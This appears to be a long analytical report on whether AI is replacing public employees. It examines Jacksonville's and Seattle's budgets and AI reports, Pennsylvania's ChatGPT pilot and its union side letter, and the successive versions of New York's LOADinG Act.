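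| Part of the city | Posts in 2024–25 | Posts in 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and Rescue | 1,902 | 1,925 | +23 |
| Finance | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Employee Services | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Building inspection | 189 | 195 | +6 |
| Information technology | 123 | 122 | −1 |
| Whole city | 8,176 | 8,199 | +23 |

Fire and Rescue gained as many posts as the whole city did, so the changes elsewhere cancelled out. Finance lost three posts, but the council approved these staffing caps about nine months before the spokesperson's statement, so they are most useful as a baseline for judging later budgets. Even later caps will give only a partial picture, because a cap is the maximum number of posts a department can fill. If Finance filled 70 of its 80 posts, the cap would still be 80 and would not reflect the ten vacancies.

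Mayor Donna Deegan proposed her next budget on 20 July 2026, five weeks after the AI instruction was reported. It would add 74 first-responder posts and eliminate six jobs outside public safety, according to Will Lahnen, who chairs the council's finance committee, in Jacksonville Today's *Deegan’s $2B budget* (2026). Lahnen did not say why the six jobs would go. Deegan (2026) told the council in *Mayor Deegan’s 2026 Budget Address* that the number of employees outside public safety would not rise, for the second year in a row. She did not mention AI, although a council that wanted lower spending would probably have welcomed news that software was saving money.

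The six jobs are less than 0.1% of the previous year's posts. Even if AI was the reason for all of them, an analyst who looked only at the city's total would see 68 more posts and conclude that AI had had no effect.

### A $300 million hole in the budget

During the summer the council was already preparing for Amendment 3, a state ballot proposal to cut the property tax on main homes. Its finance committee trimmed the mayor's plan from $2.026 billion to $2.002 billion, just below the previous year's budget, according to Jacksonville Today's *Winners and losers* (2026). The committee also held back 35% of the money for cultural and public service grants until after the vote. Farrar (2026) reported in *Is Jacksonville prepared for the $200 million shortfall if Amendment 3 passes?* that most of the roughly $30 million the committee had cut by mid-September was unlikely to be a real saving. Council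 member Ron Salem wanted to set aside $100 million, but the council set aside only a few million, according to Action News Jax's *Amendment 3 looms heavy over Jacksonville budget vote* (2026).

Voters passed the amendment in November. The council's auditors estimate that it will cut the city's property tax revenue by about $300 million, and city leaders have ruled out cuts to police and fire, according to Action News Jax's *Jacksonville faces $300M budget hole after Amendment 3* (2026). The loss will probably come in stages, and an earlier estimate put it at $180 million in the next budget.

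The cuts could be severe for everyone else. The City of Jacksonville's *FY26-27 Budget Highlights* shows that the proposed budget had about $950 million left after public safety. More than half of that was for debt, pensions and agreements with neighbouring towns, which are hard to cut. The remaining $450 million was for direct services, such as roads, parks and libraries, and for health, housing and youth programmes. A loss of $300 million would equal two-thirds of that amount. Rising property values could make up some of the loss, and the city has more than $500 million in reserves, but the reserves would cover the full loss for less than two years.

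Deegan has refused to make immediate cuts but promised a balanced, lean budget in six to eight months, according to WOKV's *Deegan rejects immediate cuts after Amendment 3 passage* (2026). If that budget has fewer posts, the tax loss alone will be enough to explain the reduction. AI could still affect which posts are cut. A manager who has to cut three posts will probably look first at a unit where software already does some of the work, such as invoice processing.

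To separate the two, the city would have to publish how many invoices each accounts clerk handled, along with errors and late payments, before and after the software arrived.

### What Seattle tells its council

Seattle's council asked for quarterly reports on AI when it worked on the city's 2026 budget. Seattle IT, the city's technology department, delivered the first on 1 April. The *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) lists 22 AI products in active use, five that the city is preparing to use and seven that it has dropped. It also lists 16 pilots in its summary, but 20 in a table that seems to include cancelled ones.

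The products include writing aids such as Grammarly and software that counts vehicles and near misses on traffic cameras. The police were piloting a tool to help direct non-emergency calls. Microsoft Copilot Chat, a chat assistant included in Seattle's existing Microsoft licences at no extra charge, was ready for all city employees.

The council had approved three larger sums:

| Purpose | Amount |
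|---|---|
| Fund to share the cost of departments' AI pilots | $400,000, once |
| AI tool for building permits | $500,000 to buy, plus $250,000 for subscriptions and integration, an ongoing cost |
| Customer service programme, partly AI, with translation and virtual agents for busy call centres | $750,000 |

These amounts are a poor guide to what AI will eventually cost. Grants and trial arrangements paid for many of the pilots, and Seattle IT expects vendors to charge little at first and much more in later years. It could not spend the $400,000 in 2025 because the process for reviewing proposals wasn't ready and the city's first AI officer started only in December. It promised that its second report would list the cost of each product.

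Training had reached few people. From May 2025 to February 2026, eight sessions drew 308 employees and two others drew 44 senior managers, while the Copilot Chat pilot alone had 500 users. Seattle IT was planning a session to teach managers that they remain responsible for work their staff do with AI.

The pilot's users estimated that Copilot Chat saved them an average of 2.5 hours a week, or 30 minutes a day. That is close to the 26 minutes a day that British officials reported, and both figures rest on users' guesses. If all 500 users saved that much, the total would equal the working time of about 31 full-time staff. Seattle IT describes the benefit as a lighter workload and better responsiveness, whereas the British government publicized its savings as a number of staff.

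Seattle IT reports a more useful result for permits. With CivCheck, a tool that checks building applications before they are submitted, the first review took about half as many days on average, and there were 35% fewer rounds of corrections. But the number of days doesn't show how many hours reviewers spend working. An application may wait ten days for a two-hour review, and better applications can shorten the wait without changing the review time much. Some of the work also moves to applicants, who have to fix their own mistakes earlier. To find out whether the city needs fewer reviewers, the council would have to ask how many applications each one handles.

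The council's request covered use, costs, partnerships and lessons, but not jobs. Seattle IT added a section on training. The department still described AI as "a tool to augment staff and service levels, not replace people", and wrote of retraining employees and moving them into new roles. The only staffing change in its section on costs is an extra post to support the new customer service system.

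Seattle and Jacksonville are testing similar software on similar work, with opposite messages about staff. The difference may reflect local politics more than what the software can do. Seattle IT consulted unions about its plans for Copilot Chat and warned that pilots without employees' input would undermine trust. But its commitment is a policy that a later administration could change. The first report covered projects from the previous mayor's term, and the new mayor, Katie Wilson, was to set her own AI strategy. A state bill to allow bargaining over AI use had also failed to advance.

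### Public employment since ChatGPT

National totals of public employees have mostly risen, which suggests that AI is not yet replacing them in large numbers. US state and local governments had more than 20 million employees in late 2025, more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The British civil service grew from about 510,000 people in March 2022 to about 550,000 in March 2025, according to the Cabinet Office.

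The exception is the US federal government, where employment fell by more than 300,000, or roughly a tenth, between October 2024 and January 2026. Most of that drop came after the Trump administration froze hiring, paid staff to resign and dismissed others. Officials made these cuts too quickly, and across too many kinds of work, for AI to be the main cause.

These totals rule out a large, general fall in public employment during the first three years of generative AI. They are much less informative about 2026, when employers introduced better tools on a larger scale. They are also too broad to show what happens in particular offices. More than half of US local government employees work in schools, so pupil numbers affect the total far more than staffing changes in a permit office do. The British figure leaves out the health service, so it would not change if Copilot replaced some of the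 505,000 NHS staff who are getting it.

### When governments give AI as a reason

It is hard to find a clear case of a government cutting a particular post and naming AI as the reason. Jacksonville's statement comes close, but it was about what might happen. Politicians elsewhere have mostly mentioned AI in plans for cuts they also wanted for other reasons.

In March 2025 the British government said it would cut departments' administration costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, expected about 10,000 civil service jobs to go. Ministers were also promoting AI as a way to run the state more cheaply. A £3.25 billion fund announced that month was to pay for both AI projects and exit schemes for civil servants. If a department used the money for both, it would be hard to tell whether the AI had made the departures possible.

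The US Internal Revenue Service cut its staff before anyone had shown that software could do the work of those who left. It lost about a quarter of its employees in the first months of 2025, mostly through offers to resign. In May the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that AI could help the agency collect taxes, and he may prove right.

Other governments attribute job cuts to budget pressure. San Antonio eliminated 67 posts in September 2025 to help close a budget shortfall, according to the City of San Antonio's *City Adopts Balanced Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025). Corpus Christi, also in Texas, cut nine vacant posts and seven filled ones in planning, parks and code enforcement. It blamed slow growth in property values and flat sales tax revenue, according to the City of Corpus Christi's *City Takes Steps to Ensure a Balanced Budget in Upcoming Fiscal Year*. Weak revenue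 is enough to explain those 16 cuts, although other cities use AI in planning and code enforcement.

The reasons officials give for job cuts are weak evidence of whether AI caused them. A mayor may blame low tax revenue to avoid a dispute with a union, and a minister who wants to look modern may credit AI with cuts that would have happened anyway.

### Posts that disappear without a layoff

Most cities cut empty posts before they dismiss anyone, so a search for layoffs will miss many of the cuts. Santa Ana, California, planned a net cut of 18 full-time posts for 2026–27, and many of the posts it proposed to delete had long been vacant, according to the City of Santa Ana. In February 2026, the City of Alexandria, Virginia (2026), listed 92 full- and part-time posts that had been open since July 2024 and that it was not advertising. It proposed to eliminate some of them.

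A long vacancy can mean that the city could not find anyone at the salary it offered, that it was saving money, or that the work was no longer needed. AI can help make a post unnecessary. If colleagues cope without the extra person because software drafts their letters, managers may decide never to fill the post. The budget would then show that the city cut a post that had been empty for two years, but not that AI contributed to the decision.

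Even a complete list of deleted posts would not show why they were deleted. Suppose an accounts office has 20 clerks and the city freezes hiring because of a tax cut. Four clerks leave during the year, and new software does the work of two. The office now has 16 clerks and can do the work of 18, and the shortfall leads to late payments, overtime or mistakes. A budget report might attribute all four lost posts to the tax cut, and a press release might attribute them all to AI, but neither would be right. Without the software, the office would still have lost four clerks, but the shortfall would have been twice as large.

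The example also shows why the effect could be delayed. If tax revenue recovers and the city lifts the freeze, managers might hire two clerks instead of four because of the software. The software would reduce employment only then, by two posts, in a year when the office was growing. An evaluator who stopped counting jobs when the freeze ended would miss the reduction.

A city could at least record how long each deleted post had been vacant, who does the work now and whether an AI tool does part of it. Some governments have started to ask for more information. New York City, for example, has laws that require it to study its own workforce. Austin has promised to consult staff before they lose their jobs to AI.

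### From 41% of tasks to a number of posts

Forecasts of what AI could do suggest far larger changes than the job counts show. In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute estimated that generative AI could support about 41% of public-sector tasks in Britain. A task that AI supports may still need a person to do it, so the estimate does not mean that two in five public employees are unnecessary. Several things have to happen before an employer can cut posts as a result of that support.

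Take an office of 100 people, and suppose that the tasks AI could support take up 41% of their working time. Apart from the 41%, the numbers here are invented:

| Step | Assumption | Equivalent posts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on tasks that AI could support | 41% of the total | 41 |
| Time saved on those tasks after checking | A quarter | About 10 |
| Saving achieved in practice, because some staff don't use the tool | 60% | About 6 |
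| Saved time that managers can gather into whole posts | Half | About 3 |

The result depends most on how much of each task the software can do without help. Someone still has to read a letter that an AI assistant drafts, while an AI agent that could receive an invoice, check it against the order and arrange payment might leave staff only the unusual cases. If AI saved three-quarters of the time on the tasks it supports instead of a quarter, about nine posts could go. Estimates from the 2024 trials are therefore a poor guide to the most time AI could save. But the last two steps depend on staff and managers, and better software does not change them automatically.

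The last step is especially difficult in small teams. A library branch with two employees can't cut 41% of a librarian's position if it needs two people in the building to stay open. Faster decisions may also bring a permit office more applications, which would use up some of the saved time.

How the tasks are spread across jobs matters as much as their total. In an office of 100 people, everyone might spend 41% of the day on work that AI could take over, and the office would have to redesign every job before it could cut many. Another office could have the same average because 41 people do only that work and the other 59 do none of it. That office could cut 41 posts if the software worked well enough. Clerks who spend all day entering invoices are like those 41 people, so a city looking for $300 million has a strong reason to consider their jobs first.

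## Pennsylvania: a ChatGPT pilot and a union agreement

Seattle's promise that AI will not replace its staff is a policy that a later mayor could drop. Pennsylvania's state government made a similar promise in March 2025, but it also signed a binding agreement on AI with one of its unions. Both came at the end of a year in which a small group of state employees tried ChatGPT.

### The employees who tried it

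Governor Josh Shapiro's administration and OpenAI announced the pilot in January 2024. It ran from March 2024 to March 2025 and gave 175 employees at 14 agencies access to ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of the chatbot. The contract barred OpenAI from training its models on the state's data.

All the participants were volunteers. The Office of Administration, which manages personnel and technology for the state, invited its own employees by email and picked a first group to cover a range of jobs. The other volunteers joined later, along with staff from other agencies. Participants tended to have postgraduate degrees, and most were aged 35 to 54, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). Nearly half (48%) had never used ChatGPT. The state warned against using the results to predict how other employees would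 fare.

Participants answered a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks, and another when the pilot ended. Of the 175 participants, 136 gave feedback. More than 85% described their experience as somewhat or very positive. Writing made up 36% of the uses they reported, research and exploring ideas 27%, and summarising 13%.

Participants found fewer uses for ChatGPT than they had hoped, as staff in North Carolina did with Copilot. Before they started, they expected to use it for six tasks on average, but they reported half as many. The state attributes this to inaccurate answers, old habits, too little time to learn, a steep learning curve and doubts about which data they could enter. One participant who searched for legal cases kept getting cases that did not exist. Another was too busy to learn the tool, although it would probably have helped with their work. ChatGPT was also bad at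 citing sources, making images and extracting text from PDF files.

### A fifth of the working day

In the exit survey, participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for an average of 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes, or 21% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. Officials in the British Copilot trial estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, or about 6%. ChatGPT may have been a better tool for some of this work, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two governments counted.

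The Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Empowering Pennsylvania’s Workforce with Generative AI* (2025) makes clear that the 95 minutes saved applies only to days on which people used ChatGPT, whereas the British survey asked about an average day. Many participants did not use it daily. In the exit survey, 30% were "superusers" who relied on it for many tasks, while 48% used it only occasionally. The news site StateScoop reported a saving of about eight hours a week, but 95 minutes a day adds up to that only if someone uses ChatGPT on all five workdays.

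It is also unclear whether participants had already subtracted the 35 minutes they spent with ChatGPT. If they meant that a job of 130 minutes now took 35, they did save 95. If they meant that ChatGPT did 95 minutes' worth of work in 35, they saved an hour. The effect of both uncertainties is large. Suppose, since the state did not publish the number of days, that the average participant used ChatGPT on two days out of five:

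| How to read the 95 minutes | Saving per working day |
|---|---|
| Participants used ChatGPT every day | 95 minutes |
| They used it on two days out of five | 38 minutes |
| They used it on two days out of five and had not subtracted the 35 minutes | 24 minutes |

The last figure is slightly below the British one. These figures are all workers' own guesses, with the weaknesses that the British trial showed. People who had given up on ChatGPT may also have ignored the exit survey, and the pilot had no comparison group.

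State officials also cited results other than minutes saved. Shapiro said the pilot had helped cut 30 days from the time needed to hire an employee. Average hiring time did fall from 90 days to 58, but as part of a wider effort to hire faster. Personnel staff used ChatGPT to help check 3,600 job descriptions, draft advertisements and write interview questions, but nobody measured how much of the 32-day reduction came from this. In another project, employees used it to help merge 93 technology policies that contractors had to follow, totaling more than 500 pages, into 34. ChatGPT surely made that work faster, though the state could have decided to shorten its rules at any time.

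### How the union got an agreement

Local 668 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) represents nearly 10,000 state employees, many of them in social services. Its president, Steve Catanese, saw the announcement of the pilot as a familiar threat to his members' jobs. He asked the state for protections, and the two sides negotiated over the winter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI*.

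The union could add a side letter on AI without waiting for its main contract to expire in 2027. It had used side letters before, including one on telework in 2021. Michelle Miller of a Harvard labour centre and Cynthia Conti-Cook of Resistance Labs advised Catanese on generative AI.

The talks produced two documents in March 2025. One was a public letter from Shapiro to state employees, dated 21 March. The other was a binding side letter between the Office of Administration and Local 668, according to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*. Partnership on AI is a non-profit founded by large technology companies.

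### Eight terms, and which of them bind the state

Shapiro's letter contains eight protections for employees. Press reports and the union's advisers also describe eight terms, but these come from both documents, so the two lists may not match exactly:

| Term | Where it appears | Could the union enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The state does not adopt AI in order to replace employees | Governor's letter | No, it is a promise |
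| Future pilots will include union-covered employees | Governor's letter | No, it is a promise |
| Employees and managers discuss AI in a joint group | Both | Yes, if the state stopped taking part |
| People oversee, review and guide what generative AI produces | Side letter | Yes |
| A public employee is a person | Side letter | Yes, but it is a definition, not a duty |
| Generative AI is a tool | Probably the side letter | The same |
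| The state guards against bias and monitors for it | Probably the side letter | Only if the wording is specific |
| The agreement has no end date | Side letter | Yes, though the two sides can renegotiate |

American unions usually enforce a contract by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken it. If the two sides can't settle the grievance, an outside arbitrator typically decides it. The side letter mainly adds access to this process. If Shapiro or a later governor ignored the public letter, Catanese could object publicly, but he would have no contract to take to an arbitrator.

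The first promise would be hard to enforce even if it were in the contract. Shapiro wrote that the state would adopt AI to improve efficiency and productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI", according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025). This describes the state's motive, so if the state bought software to speed up its work and cut jobs a year later because tax revenue had fallen, it could truthfully say it had kept its word.

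The second promise is more concrete because anyone can check whether a pilot includes union-covered staff. However, it sets no number and does not guarantee those staff any influence over what happens afterward. The first pilot already included some union-covered staff.

The most useful term, on human oversight, requires that "human workers oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs". Miller and Conti-Cook (2025) write in *Bargaining Victory* that it puts people at every step of a process, not just at the end. In a benefits office, a caseworker would decide which documents the software reads, check its summary and then make the decision. A caseworker who only clicks "approve" on a finished decision is much less likely to notice an error.

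Unions that represent benefits workers have a particular reason to want this. DC 37 in New York City says that an AI program used by Maximus, a contractor for New York State, processed more than 30,000 cases incorrectly. But people have to be able to find such errors, and Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked in the *Inquirer* whether the people checking the AI's work are trained well enough to spot subtle ones. The Los Angeles experiment with caseworkers gives some reason to doubt that they are.

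Defining a public employee as a person mattered a lot to Catanese. The main contract, as published by SEIU, already defined employees as "those persons" in the jobs it covers, so the new definition changes less than it may seem to. If the state ever claimed that software had filled a vacant post, this definition and the definition of AI as a tool could both help the union argue otherwise. Neither definition obliges the state to fill the post.

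The largest gap in the agreement is that the state could shrink an office through attrition without clearly breaking any of the eight terms. Suppose ten caseworkers process applications, and new software lets six do the same work with proper checks at every step. If four retire and the state does not replace them, people still oversee the software, every employee is still a person, and nobody has been laid off.

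The term on oversight also applies only to generative AI. In June 2025 the state's labour department rebuilt its chatbots for unemployment benefits and taxes. They match a question to an answer that officials have approved, and transfer the person to an employee if they find no match. The number of people whose questions the benefits chatbot handled entirely on its own rose by about 65%. Because the chatbot does not write new text, it may fall outside the term, although it could reduce the number of calls staff have to answer.

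AFSCME, a large union of public employees, has a longer list of demands. Its *Intro to Bargaining over AI* (2025) lists priorities that include advance notice of new tools and a role in buying them. None of the eight terms gives Local 668 a set number of days' notice or a role in procurement.

The side letter does not cover most state employees. The governor is responsible for nearly 80,000 employees, and Local 668's members make up about one in eight. The rest have only the public letter, unless their own unions negotiate something similar. Partnership on AI suggests two ways to do that. In patterning, one union uses another's agreement as the model for its own. In impact bargaining, a union accepts that management may introduce a tool but negotiates over the effects on staff, such as retraining or workload.

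### Caseworkers and the benefits system

The joint body, called the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group, consists of employees represented by Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services, which runs food benefits and other assistance. It meets regularly and stays in contact with the state's director of emerging technologies.

During its first year, caseworkers in the group discussed how AI could help with their work. The state says it used their suggestions in improvements to COMPASS, the website where residents apply for benefits. The improvements were meant to provide better customer service, speed up processing and reduce errors in food benefits, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. The state did not say which changes came from the caseworkers or how much faster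 it now processes applications. The state, which is the caseworkers' employer, has described no other concrete result of the group.

In a related project, the department has used AI since October 2025 to check documents that applicants upload. By the time of the state's 2026 update, it had checked nearly 400,000 and flagged about 30% of them for problems such as blurred images. An applicant who is told at once that a payslip is blurred can send another, which saves a caseworker from finding the problem weeks later and writing a letter about it. Caseworkers' knowledge could be valuable here because they deal with such delays every day and are more likely than a software buyer to think of fixing them. It is not clear whether the group had any part in this project.

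Miller and Conti-Cook call the group a worker board that will "oversee implementation" of generative AI, while the state says it gives employees "a greater voice". The state's description better fits what the group has done so far. It has discussed tools and made suggestions, and the known terms don't give it the power to stop a tool.

### Seventeen times as many users

By August 2026 more than 3,000 state employees were using generative AI, about 17 times as many as in the pilot, and 6,000 more were taking the training the state requires before use. Most used tools that cost the state nothing extra. The state paid $25 a month for each of the 721 employees who had ChatGPT Enterprise, or about $216,000 a year. If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $40, a licence pays for itself once it saves 38 minutes a month, not counting training. It could therefore be worth the price even if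 the 95-minute figure is much too high.

State officials said that AI had improved efficiency without eliminating jobs, and no publicly known dispute had tested the agreement. This is weak evidence that the agreement works, because employees were using AI mainly for fairly basic tasks, such as reading handwritten clemency applications and sorting customer requests, so the state had little occasion to break it. The agreement would face a harder test if the state had to cut its budget, as Jacksonville now does. Sharma expects governments short of money to be tempted to spend less on people as the technology improves.

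Catanese told the *Inquirer* that what he had won was not "fully guaranteed forever," though he thought almost no other public employees in the country had as much. He said most of his members had serious concerns about their long-term future, while others hoped AI would lighten their workload. So far it has been hard for them to find out, because state policy forbids employees to enter personal or confidential information into AI tools, and a caseworker can't get much help with a case without describing the applicant. The pilot also drew heavily on the Office of Administration, so it is a poor guide to what AI would do for most of Local 668's members.

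Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written about these tools, thought governments should first find out where their services go wrong, then use AI only if it is the best remedy. Governments can learn little about either question from the number of employees with access to AI.

### Goldsmith's wider bargain

Stephen Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former mayor of Indianapolis who was also a deputy mayor of New York, thinks cities should strike this kind of bargain on a larger scale. In *Union Members and Bots, Holding Hands*, Goldsmith (2026) notes that New York City's budget office projects gaps totalling more than $23 billion from 2028 to 2030, before paying for Mayor Zohran Mamdani's plans for free buses and universal childcare. He argues that AI offers an alternative to the usual choice between higher taxes and fewer services, because the city could use it to change how the government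 works and provide better services at lower cost. He sees an opening in a committee that Mamdani has set up with the unions to modernise the civil service.

Data-Smart City Solutions, Goldsmith's website at Harvard, makes a related case but accepts that mayors will have to persuade union leaders, who are often sceptical of managers and politicians. It advises mayors who get on well with unions to start now and to show that people remain involved in every decision. It also suggests that giving public employees real discretion would help cities recruit younger staff who are comfortable with technology.

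Goldsmith has some experience of this. Stitt writes in *Rethinking Public-Service Unions* that Goldsmith, as mayor from 1992 to 2000, could have gutted the city's unions under local law but chose to work with them. Stitt was Goldsmith's deputy, so he is not a neutral source, and many people at the time saw Goldsmith mainly as a privatiser.

The phrase "at lower cost" is the difficult part of such a bargain. Much of a city's spending goes on staff, so large savings probably mean fewer posts, or at least fewer than the city would otherwise need. Cutting posts through attrition would be a compromise, but the union would still lose members, and the remaining staff could have more work. Before helping to find savings, a union would want the city to put in writing how much of the money would go to pay, training or shorter hours.

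### Does bargaining slow things down?

Some critics think unions already have too much influence. City Journal, a conservative magazine, accuses "entrenched interests" of resisting tools that could rescue city budgets, and cites a bargaining bill in Washington State as an example. It quotes a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could save 35% of government labour costs. If that were right, each year of negotiation would be very expensive. But a potential saving of that size does not mean that governments would employ a third fewer staff, for the same reasons that 41% of tasks came to only about three posts in a hundred in the earlier example.

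The Washington State Labor Council (2025) replied that bargaining over AI would not restrict the state's ability to modernise. It argued that the legislators who passed a management rights law 23 years earlier could not have anticipated AI, and that negotiating over each use as it comes up would hold back development less than strict legislation would.

Pennsylvania's experience partly supports the unions. The number of users grew quickly after the agreement, so the agreement did not block the technology, though it may have slowed adoption. In February 2026 Massachusetts announced that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 executive-branch employees, while Pennsylvania had reached about 4% of its workforce by August. The training requirement is a more obvious cause of that difference than the side letter, which sets no waiting period.

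### A voice but no veto

Workers' objection is that a joint group lets employees give their views but leaves the decisions to managers. Other employers have given workers more power. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses the German telecoms company Deutsche Telekom as a case study. The company's works council, which employees elect, shares in decisions about whether to prohibit a tool. Managers who need the council's consent have a reason to take its concerns seriously from the start.

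Employees can also be consulted too late for their advice to matter. Kaiser Permanente, a private American health provider, and an alliance of its unions tried to agree on how to work together on AI. They differed over what it meant to involve workers from "inception", according to MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Inception could mean when a manager first has an idea, or when the company is ready to test a product. Unions prefer the first definition because they can still influence what the employer buys at that stage. Managers worry that this isn't feasible, which is a reasonable concern because hundreds of ideas go nowhere.

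Negotiated agreements can help even when workers have no veto over AI tools, because workers know where a service fails, and a group that meets regularly can respond to new tools faster than a legislature can amend a law. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes an Italian communications union that found it could take part in governing AI tools even if it could not stop them. An Irish finance union found its employer as uncertain about AI as its members were, which made early protections easier to present as good for both sides. These are success stories told largely by the people who negotiated the agreements, so they show that such agreements are possible but not how often unions fail to get one.

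Even Partnership on AI concludes that unions may need more help to design adequate long-term protection against displacement. A veto over software would not provide that protection either, since an employer can still cut posts for lack of money and leave the remaining staff to manage with their existing tools. Protecting posts requires a rule that covers them directly, and New York State has put one into law.

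## New York State: a ban on displacing public employees with AI

The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, known as the LOADinG Act, forbids public employers in New York to use AI in a way that causes employees to lose their jobs, hours or pay, or to transfer employees' current duties to an AI system. Unlike Pennsylvania's side letter, it protects staff whose unions have not negotiated any terms on AI. The legislature has rewritten the act three times since December 2024, and several published summaries, including some from unions that supported it, still describe rules that no longer exist.

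### Four versions in 14 months

The bill that Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis introduced in June 2023 required state agencies to disclose their automated decision-making systems, assess them before use and have people review certain decisions. It contained nothing about jobs. Gonzalez added the job protections on 3 June 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history of the law by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that opposes it.

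Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 21 December 2024, but she wanted changes. In her approval statement, quoted in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* (Justin, 2024), she said the changes would clarify what agencies must disclose and protect employees' rights under union contracts. New York governors often agree on such amendments with legislative leaders before signing a bill. Hochul has done so with about one bill in seven, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. They negotiate in private, so the public can't tell who asked for which change.

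The job protections reached more employers with each of the last two versions, while the rules on human review disappeared, came back and disappeared again:

| Signed | Human review and impact assessments | Whose jobs the act protects |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Yes, for state agencies | Employees of state agencies and public authorities |
| February 2025 | No | The same |
| December 2025 | Yes, for all levels of government | The same, plus school districts and public universities |
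| February 2026 (in force) | No | The same, plus counties, cities, towns, villages, special districts and community colleges |

The 2024 act also barred agencies from transferring to AI "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". The legislature deleted this clause in February 2025, before it took effect (New York State Assembly, *A. 433*). The deletion matters most when an employee retires.

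The current wording comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, which became law on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026). *A. 9487* (2026) is the same bill as introduced in the New York State Assembly.

S. 8831 extended the job protections to counties, cities, towns and villages. The December act had extended them only to education, and its clauses for school districts barred the transfer of duties performed by *state* employees, apparently by mistake. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence*, a leaflet from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), says that local staff have been protected since 19 December 2025. This appears to be right, because S. 8831 applies retroactively from the date the December act took effect.

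Online copies of the law may be out of date. Counsel Stack's *Suspension or demotion upon the abolition or reduction of positions* has the job clause as it stood in December 2025, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Education Law Section 115* shows a section that S. 8831 repealed.

### What became of human review

The act now requires neither human review of AI decisions nor impact assessments. The 2024 version would have barred state agencies from using an automated system to deliver benefits, or in work affecting people's rights or safety, without continuing review by trained people with the power to overrule it. Agencies would also have had to test the system for accuracy and bias. The legislature deleted these rules ten months before they were due to take effect.

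The December 2025 act brought back impact assessments and a form of human review, and extended both to local governments. A late draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 7599-B* (2025), would have required a new assessment at least every two years and required agencies to stop using any tool that produced discriminatory results. The act's rules were due to take effect a year after the governor signed it, but S. 8831 repealed them after eight weeks, before they applied to anyone.

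Many summaries have missed this change. CSEA's *Advocate* (2026) told members in June that the law required meaningful human review and regular impact assessments. In early 2026, DC 37 described the December 2024 act as still awaiting the governor's signature and as including both requirements. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview*, a guide to state laws, describes the 2024 rules as current law. New York State United Teachers (2025), the state teachers' union, wrote that the February 2025 amendment required human review, when the amendment had removed that requirement. Byte Back, a newsletter, reported the removal correctly at the time.

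The mistake could mislead people who need help, such as a claimant who objects that no official checked an AI's decision. That claimant has no case under this act, though other laws may help. A separate state policy calls for human oversight of AI, but in April 2025 the state comptroller found that New York had no process for monitoring whether agencies followed it.

### Which software and which losses count

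The original ban applied to any "automated decision-making system", which covered software that automated, supported or replaced human decisions. The present ban applies to an "artificial intelligence system". Under Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E*, such a system must make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and its use must be able to directly affect the public. That means controlling or meaningfully influencing activities that affect people's safety, welfare or rights, such as decisions about benefits, housing or child welfare. The definition includes generative AI, but not basic calculations, basic automation or systems that follow fixed if-then rules.

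These limits could exclude a lot of office work. Software that copies figures from a supplier's invoice into an accounting system has little influence on anyone's rights or welfare, and may also count as basic automation. The act might therefore not protect accounts clerks in New York, the group that looked most exposed in Jacksonville.

The act bars employers from using AI in a way that results in "discharge, displacement or loss of position", though it does not define displacement. This includes partial displacement, such as a cut in non-overtime hours, wages or benefits. The separate ban on transferring existing duties applies even if the employee keeps the same job and pay. The act also protects existing union contracts, civil service status and other terms of employment.

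The legislature put these protections into section 80 of the Civil Service Law, which governs layoffs. Elsewhere in that section, to "displace" a colleague means to take a more junior employee's job after losing one's own, a practice Americans call bumping. The AI clause probably does not use the word in that narrow sense, because it refers to partial displacement.

Section 80 still allows a government to abolish posts "because of economy". If a New York county lost as much tax revenue as Jacksonville, it could lay off clerks in the same year it bought AI. A union would have to argue that the AI, not the budget, caused the layoffs, and the act has no test for cases where both contributed. The layoffs would usually start with the most recently appointed staff, regardless of whose work the AI had taken over.

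Outside New York City, about 452,000 people worked full-time for local governments in 2022, most of them for school districts, according to the Manhattan Institute. The act does not cover employees of private contractors, so staff at Maximus, which processes cases for the state, could not use the law if the company replaced them with AI.

### Public lists and private complaints

State agencies must publish a list each year of the tools they use to automate or replace decisions about hiring, pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Local governments, school districts and public universities must do this only "to the extent feasible", and their first lists are due on 30 December 2026. The state's technology office must also publish an inventory of state agencies' AI systems. None of these lists has to include how many employees used to do the work or what happened to their posts, so unions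 could not use them to find displaced workers. The act also does not give unions advance notice of new tools, the remedy that California's legislature tried.

The job clause names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. The Manhattan Institute expects most disputes to reach the Public Employment Relations Board, the state body that rules on public-sector labour disputes. A union could also file a grievance if its contract covered the change. Laid-off employees could probably ask a court to overturn the layoffs, as they can when an employer breaks other civil service rules.

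### A chatbot, a vacant post and a drafting assistant

Nobody has published a ruling on the disputed words, so the answers in these invented cases are only the most likely ones.

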